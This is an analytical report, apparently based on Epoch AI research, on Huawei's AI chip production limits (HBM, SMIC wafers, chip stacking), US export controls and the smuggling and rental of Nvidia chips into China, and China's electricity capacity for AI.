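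CXMT is about two generations behind the leaders. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is probably making stacks of eight dies, because Huawei offers the 950DT with 96 gigabytes as well as 144. Four eight-die stacks would supply 96 gigabytes, while 144 would need stacks of 12. Ma (2026) reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, that in September 2026 CXMT began mass production on a new generation of its basic memory process and announced two LPDDR chips. Those chips are more useful for products like the 950PR than for HBM.

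An increase in memory wafer production takes months to raise Ascend output. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip. The chips completed in 2026 therefore depend on wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was making far fewer than 30,000 a month. Together, these two adjustments reduce the 2026 estimate by a factor of four compared with multiplying the year-end rate by 12.

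Huawei also has to share CXMT's HBM with other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as those designers expand. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia would produce over 20 times as much.

The 1% forecast leaves out chips without HBM. One such chip, the 950PR, adds three times as much compute in 2026 as the Ascends with Chinese HBM. Together they come to half a million H100e, or about 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's earlier roadmap that the company would keep using memory other than HBM, but Huawei has since announced a 960PR for 2027. If that chip also avoids HBM, China could use domestic parts to produce several times as much compute that year as the HBM-only forecast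 projects, though mostly in chips suited to prefill.

Epoch AI worked through an optimistic case for 2030 in which all Chinese memory makers together start 2 million wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and devote 30% of them to HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as in late 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 million to 18 million H100e a year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. With 1.4 million wafers a month and everything else unchanged, the range falls to about 8 million to 13 million. Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation because it had to guess the performance and memory of a chip that Huawei hasn't described in detail.

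### Why extra memory will buy less compute

The gap in output between Nvidia and Huawei is the product of two ratios. The first compares Nvidia's supply of usable HBM with the amount Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers. The second compares how much compute each company builds per gigabyte of HBM.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei on Chinese HBM alone | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
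| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

CXMT's expansion closes most of the memory gap, but Nvidia's faster chips offset much of the gain. HBM would still limit how many Ascend chips Huawei could make in 2028, but each extra gigabyte would support only a ninth as much compute as it does for Nvidia, so Huawei couldn't catch up by matching Nvidia's memory supply.

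The growing difference in compute per gigabyte comes from Huawei's and Nvidia's differing access to manufacturing. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, for a fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970 in 2028. Improvements in SMIC's process should contribute a factor of only 1.2. The remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mainly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies have lower yields, and a fault in a larger package wastes more good silicon. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, but it fills them with denser dies.

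Part of the difference comes from Nvidia's own shortage of memory. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra will have only 256 gigabytes, which raises its compute per gigabyte without making the chip compute any faster. As a check, the bandwidth row puts Huawei's 2028 output at about 3% of Nvidia's, three times its share of compute. That figure is probably the better guide for decode, which is usually limited by bandwidth.

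If Huawei copied Nvidia and put less memory beside each logic die, it would need more logic dies for the same amount of memory. SMIC's wafer supply could then become the main limit on Huawei's output.

Software widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. The 950 should be easier to program because Huawei added circuits that support the programming style of Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI thinks the shortage may speed up improvement, since Chinese laboratories have to get more out of Ascend chips and can report problems to Huawei.

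### Two ways past the density limit

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies. Its technique, called LogicFolding, divides a block of circuitry between two dies and bonds one on top of the other, so twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The bond joins copper pads on the facing surfaces directly, which allows far more connections than the solder bumps between memory dies. Some signals can pass to the other layer instead of crossing the die on a long wire, and shorter wires let the chip run faster or use less power.

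Huawei also hopes to place memory on top of the logic. In a normal package, data enters a logic die through its edges. Doubling the die's width quadruples the area available for arithmetic circuits but only doubles the length of the edges. With memory on top, connections could cover the whole face of the die, so their number would grow with its area.

Huawei first used the technique in phones, folding the most critical parts of its 2026 Kirin processor. It reports 54% more transistors for a given area, and either a 13% higher top speed or a 41% reduction in power, depending on the settings. Huawei plans three more generations of folded phone chips before the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. By 2031 it aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm-class process with transistors that are still 5 nm-class. Such a chip would probably use more power and cost more than a true 1.4 nm chip.

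Moving from phones to AI chips will be hard, partly because of low yields. A fab that bonds whole wafers together can't choose which dies are paired, and both dies in a pair have to work. At the phone die's 70% yield, about half the pairs are good, but the yield formula gives fewer than 2% for 800-square-millimetre dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones avoids this loss, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends most on the machines that join whole wafers. Heat is another problem, because an Ascend draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip draws about 10.

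China has some advantages here. Its packaging industry is large and experienced, the memory maker YMTC already bonds copper to copper in its storage chips, and Chinese companies can still import most of the bonding tools. Huawei may well get folded Ascends to work. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack 1.6 nm-class dies in Feynman in 2028, two years before Huawei stacks much less dense ones.

An EUV machine made in China would address the problem more directly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production, mostly because the light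 source, mirrors and positioning system all had to become reliable enough to run day and night. China may need less time because it knows the design works and has hired engineers who once worked on it.

The machines that Chinese companies have publicly shown are much simpler. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment displayed a model of a new "dry" DUV machine in November 2026. The company said its machines had helped make more than 10 million wafers for Chinese manufacturers. Dry machines can't print as finely as the immersion DUV machines that SMIC uses for 7 nm, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. But dry machines can print less demanding layers, freeing the imported machines for the finest ones.

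### Who else wants SMIC's wafers

Huawei made about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in 2025. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, reported by 张, companies shipped about 4 million AI cards in China that year. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Chinese companies 1.65 million. Huawei shipped 812,000, Alibaba's chip company T-Head 265,000, and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin and the specialist Cambricon about 116,000 each. The cards differ greatly in speed, so these counts are a poor measure of compute.

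Chinese chip designers are gaining market share at home. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take 56% of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 46%. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would take another 23%, leaving foreign suppliers with 21%. Cambricon's chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. MetaX, a smaller company, says its C600 chip went into mass production in May using only Chinese manufacturing.

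These companies can't use TSMC for advanced AI chips, so they compete for the same Chinese fabs. In July, Liang and Li (2026) wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen chipmakers want SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity, and that they consider the shortage a more immediate problem for China than chip design.

Patel and colleagues were less concerned about wafer supply. In what they called a conservative estimate, they put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the 25 chips per wafer calculated above, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need only 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of the 2026 capacity. At McGuire's pessimistic 10% yield, they would need about 12,000, or 20%.

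Phones take much of the rest. McGuire estimates that Huawei makes over 50 million phone chips a year, which would use roughly 13,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield. That should still leave more than half of SMIC's estimated capacity for everyone else, which seems inconsistent with 15 companies competing for it. Either SMIC has fewer advanced wafers than SemiAnalysis estimated, yields are worse than these figures assume, or the other designers want many more chips than they get.

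Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues cited reports that these could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, and put Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, the fourth highest in the world. If the fabs reach good yields, SMIC would have more capacity to make chips for companies such as Cambricon, though Huawei and these companies would all still need memory.

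If memory stopped limiting output, logic capacity would soon become a limit. With unlimited memory and all 60,000 of its wafers a month used for the Ascend 950, SMIC could supply dies for 18 million chips a year, at 25 chips per wafer. That is about 9 million H100e before packaging losses, which is ten times Huawei's expected output in 2026 but only 40% of Nvidia's.

### The more hopeful forecasts

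In September 2026 Huawei brought its roadmap forward. The Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early, according to 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, a report on a speech by Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao. The 970 and 980 are to follow in 2028 and 2029. The 960PR will do 4-bit arithmetic at twice the expected speed, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

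This weakens a forecast that Epoch AI made before the announcement. Epoch compared Rubin's 4-bit speed with the Ascend 950's and expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. If the 960PR does four times as many operations as the 950, rather than the usual two, Rubin would be a little over four times as fast as the 960PR. But a company can announce a chip well before it can make many, and 4-bit speed doesn't count towards H100e.

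The new schedule does less for total output because the chips need so much memory. The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 9.6 trillion bytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times as much memory as in the 96-gigabyte 950DTs that Epoch AI assumes for 2026. If the 960DT doubles the 950's 8-bit speed, Huawei would get a third less compute from each gigabyte by switching to it, so the switch wouldn't raise total compute as long as HBM is the binding constraint. Customers may still prefer the 960DT, since a large model would fit on fewer chips.

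Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, puts less weight on individual chips. Chan argues that better packaging, optical networks and whole-system design are narrowing the effective gap, The Straits Times reported. These improvements affect how much of their rated performance chips deliver when they work together, so they could raise the value of each Ascend without increasing the number Huawei can make.

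Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every available logic die, but they expected a shortage of HBM to keep output below a million. They thought the foreign stockpile would run out around the end of 2025 and that CXMT could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Their forecast for CXMT is close to Epoch AI's, but their total for Huawei looks too low. This is partly because some of the stockpile lasted into 2026, and partly because they dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for large-scale inference, whereas Huawei found a use for it by designing a chip for prefill alone.

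McGuire is the most pessimistic about China, and argues on that basis that the United States should keep its controls. The median case in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* has Huawei making 400,000 AI chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and the aggressive case doubles each number. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, but Patel and colleagues put that year's output at 805,000. IDC's figure of 812,000 supports the higher estimate. 杨 reports that Huawei says it has installed more than 1,000 of its 910C clusters, which also supports the higher estimate. At the standard 384 chips each, those clusters alone would hold more than 384,000 chips, though Huawei may have made some of them in 2026.

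On this evidence, McGuire's aggressive case was about right for 2025. Even in that case, Huawei's compute is only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI gets almost the same percentage for 2026, starting from memory instead of assumed chip numbers. The percentage falls in McGuire's forecast because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei can increase production, though the accelerated roadmap could slow that fall.

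The brokerage Bernstein forecasts that China's supply of AI chips will exceed Chinese demand by 2028. This could happen even if Huawei made only a few percent as much compute as Nvidia. The forecast depends on how one measures demand. If demand means what Chinese companies spend now, supply could catch up fairly soon, because American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, by McGuire's account. But McGuire also argues that Chinese companies spend little because they can't get enough chips. If so, they would buy more as supply grew, and demand would stay ahead of supply.

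SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, doesn't expect the shortage to end by then. Writing about the company's November 2026 results, Ma reports that Zhao said the industry expects a severe lack of capacity in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. Zhao thinks the supply of AI memory may roughly meet demand after that, while computing chips could remain scarce.

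## US export controls and the foreign chips China still gets

The gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's is partly a result of American law. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of finished AI chips and the machines that make them. It added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Chinese companies still get foreign chips by buying them under licence, smuggling them or renting them abroad. In 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200, the best chip China could legally buy, off the mainland.

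### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. It judges a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), the score that combines speed with the number of bits. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needs one if it packs enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon. Without this density test, a buyer could get round the limit by linking many small chips.

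Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is slightly below 2,400, where a stricter density limit begins. Its die measures roughly 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 3, under the limit of 3.2 for chips with a TPP below 2,400.

The memory rule also uses a density, bandwidth divided by the area of the stack. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, generally passes and newer standards generally don't. But the rule covers only loose stacks. Memory already packaged with a logic die falls under the chip rules, so an H20 could carry into China modern Korean memory that Huawei couldn't buy separately.

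Most of these goods come from outside the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chip depends on American equipment and design software, so a sale from Taiwan to China needs an American licence. Washington also relies on the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own companies' exports of chipmaking machines.

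Since October 2023, BIS's chip controls have blocked sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

### From the H800 to the H200

The original rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could also exchange 600 billion bytes a second with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same AI computing speed. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test, which stopped sales of both chips, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth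 memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls.

Policy under President Trump has been less consistent. The government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The halt left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.

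BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, replacing its presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That covers the H200, at about 15,800, but not Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export, and that BIS still applies a presumption of denial to licences for shipments from other countries. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China. When it enters the United States, it incurs a 25% tariff, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says applies to advanced chips imported for customers elsewhere. The US Constitution forbids taxes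 on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports.

| Rules from | Best Nvidia data-centre chip China could legally buy | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | About 15,800 |
| October 2023 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Neither the H20 nor anything faster | Below 2,368 |
| July 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence | About 15,800 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's B300, the best chip it sold in the United States at the time, has 23.6 times the TPP of an H20 but only 3.54 times that of an H200. Per dollar, the change reduces the B300's advantage from 5.2 times to 2.6 times.

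### How many H200s reached China

By May 2026 the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, after Beijing began to issue import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

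Many of Nvidia's H200s ended up in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) put the stock there at about 600,000 in early November. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

Beijing restricts the imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they might be allowed to buy limited quantities for training, with total approvals possibly below 200,000 chips. For inference, officials wanted the companies to turn first to Chinese processors. This division suits Huawei's chips, which have done worse at training, and reserves a large market for Chinese suppliers.

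Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, AsiaOne reported. That would total 30,000 to 80,000 chips if "several" means three to eight companies, or 100,000 if it means all ten approved buyers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would pay for a similar number, 80,000 H200s.

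At the same price, the chips held in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales. Either Nvidia hasn't yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the figure of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, is too high. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It didn't explain why or say whether it would resume.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 50,000 H200s had reached the mainland by early December 2026, with a range of 30,000 to 100,000. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips add about 50,000 H100e, or 6% of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

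Early in the year, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in 2026, about 60% of it as legally imported H200s and 25% as Chinese-made Ascends. At roughly 2.3 H100e per B300, that implies about 440,000 H200s, far more than the estimates above. On those estimates, H200s make up about 5% of the combined H200 and Huawei total, and counting smuggled chips and other Chinese designs would lower that share. Even if Beijing released all the chips in Hong Kong before the end of the year, the share would reach only about 40%.

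Grunewald's total was closer. Huawei's expected output and the delivered H200s come to about 930,000 H100e, well within his range of roughly 350,000 to 1.4 million. He overestimated how many H200s Beijing would let in and underestimated how much compute Huawei could make, partly with chips that don't need HBM.

China may soon get more compute from a weaker Nvidia product than it has from the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price above $35 billion, AsiaOne reported. If each card has a TPP just under 2,400, the orders would add up to about 450,000 H100e, nine times as much as the H200s delivered. However, these are still orders, and Beijing could restrict them too.

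### Front companies and smuggled servers

Before American enforcement tightened, Huawei ordered its TSMC dies through front companies. Chip factories now have to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless its designer is on an approved list or the chip meets other tests. BIS narrowed those tests in November 2026. McGuire welcomed the change because the government hadn't been fully enforcing the earlier version.

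Smugglers deal in finished servers. Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 with shipping Nvidia GPUs to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through the same two countries, with false paperwork about who would use them. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips through 5G networks, describes both cases and notes that investigators had to piece them together from shipping and payment records months or years later.

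The total is much harder to establish. *5G CATS* cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is 25,000 chips. A full year at that rate would add up to 100,000 chips, probably more than licensed H200 sales delivered in 2026, but nobody has shown that the rate lasted.

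Prices suggest that smugglers can't meet demand. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, around three times its price a year earlier, according to a person AsiaOne cited. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which China can't legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan.

BIS has too few people and too little money to check many chips in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that private companies help by validating documents and other evidence from exporters and chip owners. Smugglers could forge such evidence, but each additional check would raise their costs. Nvidia has developed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips.

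### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't buy, as long as the chips stayed outside China. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, expected one cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Southeast Asia to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That would be around 575,000 H100e, or two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year. Renting was therefore probably China's largest source of foreign compute in 2026, although counts of chips inside the country don't include it.

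The new BIS rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or 210 B300s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large customer across several buildings.

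Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. BIS will take public comments until 19 January.

How much compute China loses will depend on licensing and enforcement. If BIS refuses licences for the large existing clusters, Chinese developers could lose more compute than they ever gained from the H200 trade. But the rule applies only where the supplier has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer, so these customers have a reason to rent through companies that appear to be based elsewhere.

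### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell who is behind a purchase. Much of the public information about it comes from reporting by *The New York Times*, which McGuire summarises. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, about three weeks after BIS blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. A newly created Singaporean company had taken ownership of Megaspeed four days before the certification. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without licences because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

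Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, accepted in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres and getting the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Megaspeed reportedly went on receiving Nvidia chips from other companies. McGuire suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The export rules don't stop Chinese-owned companies from buying AI chips inside the United States.

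Several allegations remain unproven. McGuire treats Megaspeed as a Chinese shell company that diverted chips, and asks whether Nvidia ignored warning signs. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of lying about diversion. Huang denied lying and said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

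The hearing didn't establish how many chips Megaspeed bought or where they are now. If they stayed in Southeast Asia and Alibaba rented them, the renting was probably legal at the time, though the sales would still have needed licences if Megaspeed's real headquarters were in China. If somebody moved them to China, that was smuggling. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, so the question may end up in court.

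### Do the controls work?

Supporters argue that the controls limit both the number and the quality of China's AI chips. Huawei is far behind Nvidia in both, and its chips would improve quickly if TSMC could make them and SK Hynix could supply the memory. Chinese buyers also pay about three times last year's price for H200 servers, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese chips were good substitutes.

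Critics reply that the controls encourage China to replace American technology and deprive American companies of a large market. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that links the restrictions to greater Chinese self-reliance. They also measured how often developers copied open-source AI projects to make their own versions around major American policy announcements. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. That is evidence of a turn towards open software, but it doesn't show that the controls caused the turn, and it is little help in judging whether they have led Huawei to make better chips.

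China's policy of self-reliance predates the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace it to the Thirteenth Five-Year Plan, which covered 2016 to 2020. The controls may have made the policy more urgent, especially after Washington stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months, but China would have tried to build its own AI chips anyway.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the controls can preserve the gap for long. They compare the controls with Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is weaker for the most advanced tools, because a skilled mechanic could reproduce a spinning machine from memory, while an EUV machine depends on specialised suppliers in several countries. Some knowledge still reaches China, though, through engineers who worked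 on the original EUV machine and then on China's prototype.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating chip controls and tool controls as one policy. Blocking H200s gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but Huawei already sells everything it can make. Extra demand can't increase Ascend production while memory is short, although higher profits could pay for more research and factories. On present evidence, the controls on tools and high-bandwidth memory directly limit Chinese production, while the chip controls limit imports without speeding up production much in the short term.

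Export controls also cost Nvidia less than one might expect from the size of the Chinese market. The $2.4 billion it earned from licensed Hopper sales was about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua reported as $115.8 billion. As long as the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits output, Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what it doesn't sell to China. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong contain about as much memory as 300,000 B300s. Lost sales would matter more once memory is plentiful, or if Chinese developers got so used to Huawei's software that they never returned to Nvidia's.

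Prices and stocks over the next two years should help to settle the argument. If H200 prices in China fell without a rise in imports or a drop in demand for AI, that would mean Chinese chips were replacing H200s. If unsold Ascends built up, that would mean demand, rather than supply, was limiting Huawei's sales, and imports would then slow its growth. For now, Huawei is raising prices and has postponed its foreign sales, which suggests that supply is still the limit. In chipmaking tools, Chinese manufacturers receive state support both for machines that China can't import and for similar ones that it can, so faster progress on the restricted machines would suggest that the controls themselves speed up substitution.

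### The bills before Congress

McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures strengthening the controls before the end of 2026. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so that a president couldn't lift it in a trade deal. *The H200 Paradox*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, describes an earlier version that passed its House committee by 42 votes to 2. That version would have set a two-year ban and let Congress veto future licences.

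The MATCH Act could have a greater effect on Chinese production. It would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion DUV machines, which SMIC uses to make 7 nm-class chips. SMIC would keep the machines it has but would find it harder to add capacity or make up for low yields by processing more wafers. The effect would take a few years to appear, because memory currently limits Huawei more than logic dies do.

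Congress has little time to pass either bill. Its term ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

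## China's electricity supply for AI

American export controls have little effect on China's power system, which is the largest in the world and uses mostly Chinese equipment. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added about ten times as much capacity. Its data centres use only about 1% of its electricity. Electricity therefore doesn't limit Chinese AI at present, although less of the supply is spare or cheap than one might expect from these figures.

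### What each country generates and adds

China consumed 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The official count includes losses on power lines, so it is close to total generation. China's statistics bureau, 国家统计局 (2026), gives a lower generation figure of 9,716 TWh because it counts only the larger producers. The United States generated roughly 4,300 TWh in 2024. Its installed capacity that year was a third of China's, or somewhat over 1.1 TW, according to the energy think tank Ember, cited in Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*.

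China added 543 GW of power capacity in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI* (2026). That included 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The American figure includes 15 GW of batteries, which store power but don't generate it, while China's total excludes them.

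The 543 GW of generating capacity that China added in 2025 should produce about 120 GW on average. Wind and solar accounted for 434 GW of the additions. They made up 47.3% of China's total capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied 22% of the year's electricity, according to China's State Council (2026). That share is about 2,300 TWh, or 260 GW on average, from plants whose combined nameplate capacity averaged about 1.6 TW over the year. Chinese wind and solar plants therefore produce about 16% of their nameplate capacity on average, so the 434 GW should average about 70 GW. The other 109 GW was mostly coal, gas and hydropower. China's plants other than wind and solar average about 46% of nameplate, and at that rate the 109 GW would add 50 GW.

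If US solar averages a quarter of its nameplate capacity, wind a third and gas a half, the capacity added in 2025 would average about 11 GW of output. Closures reduce the net gain, since US gas capacity grew by 5.7 GW in 2025 while coal capacity fell by 4.4 GW, according to Electrek (2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Annual generation | About 10,400 TWh (2025) | About 4,300 TWh (2024) |
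| Installed capacity | 3.89 TW at the end of 2025, 4.16 TW in October 2026 | 1.1 to 1.2 TW (2024) |
| Added in 2025 | 543 GW | 38 GW, plus 15 GW of batteries |
| Likely average output of the 2025 additions | 120 GW | 11 GW |
| Expected in 2026 | Over 350 GW | 62 GW, plus 24 GW of batteries |
| Likely average output of the 2026 additions | 90 GW | 18 GW |

China added about eleven times as much new electricity supply as the United States in 2025. That ratio could fall to about five in 2026 if American developers build everything they planned at the start of the year. The China Electricity Council, the industry's trade association, counted 250 GW of new Chinese capacity in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 30% less than in the same months of 2025. In July it expected 400 GW for the whole year, according to Yicai Global's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* (2026). By October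 it had cut its forecast to a little over 350 GW, as the newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026).

The slowdown makes a much-quoted BloombergNEF forecast look too high. Early in 2026, the research firm projected that China would add more than 3.4 TW of capacity over five years, almost six times as much as the United States. After a year at 350 GW, China would have to average more than 750 GW a year over the remaining four to reach that total.

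### How China built the system

The central government sets targets for the power system in five-year plans, and state-owned companies build most of the grid to meet them. These companies don't need a signed customer for every line, so they can build ahead of demand. As a result, data centres in China seldom have to wait for a connection, whereas American developers can wait years. David Fishman of the consultancy The Lantau Group told Bloomberg that connecting to the grid was "a non-issue in China". Grid companies invested more than 600 billion yuan (about $90 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to China's National Energy Administration (NEA). The latest energy plan is the first to mention computing power, with the aim of running it on green sources, according to the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

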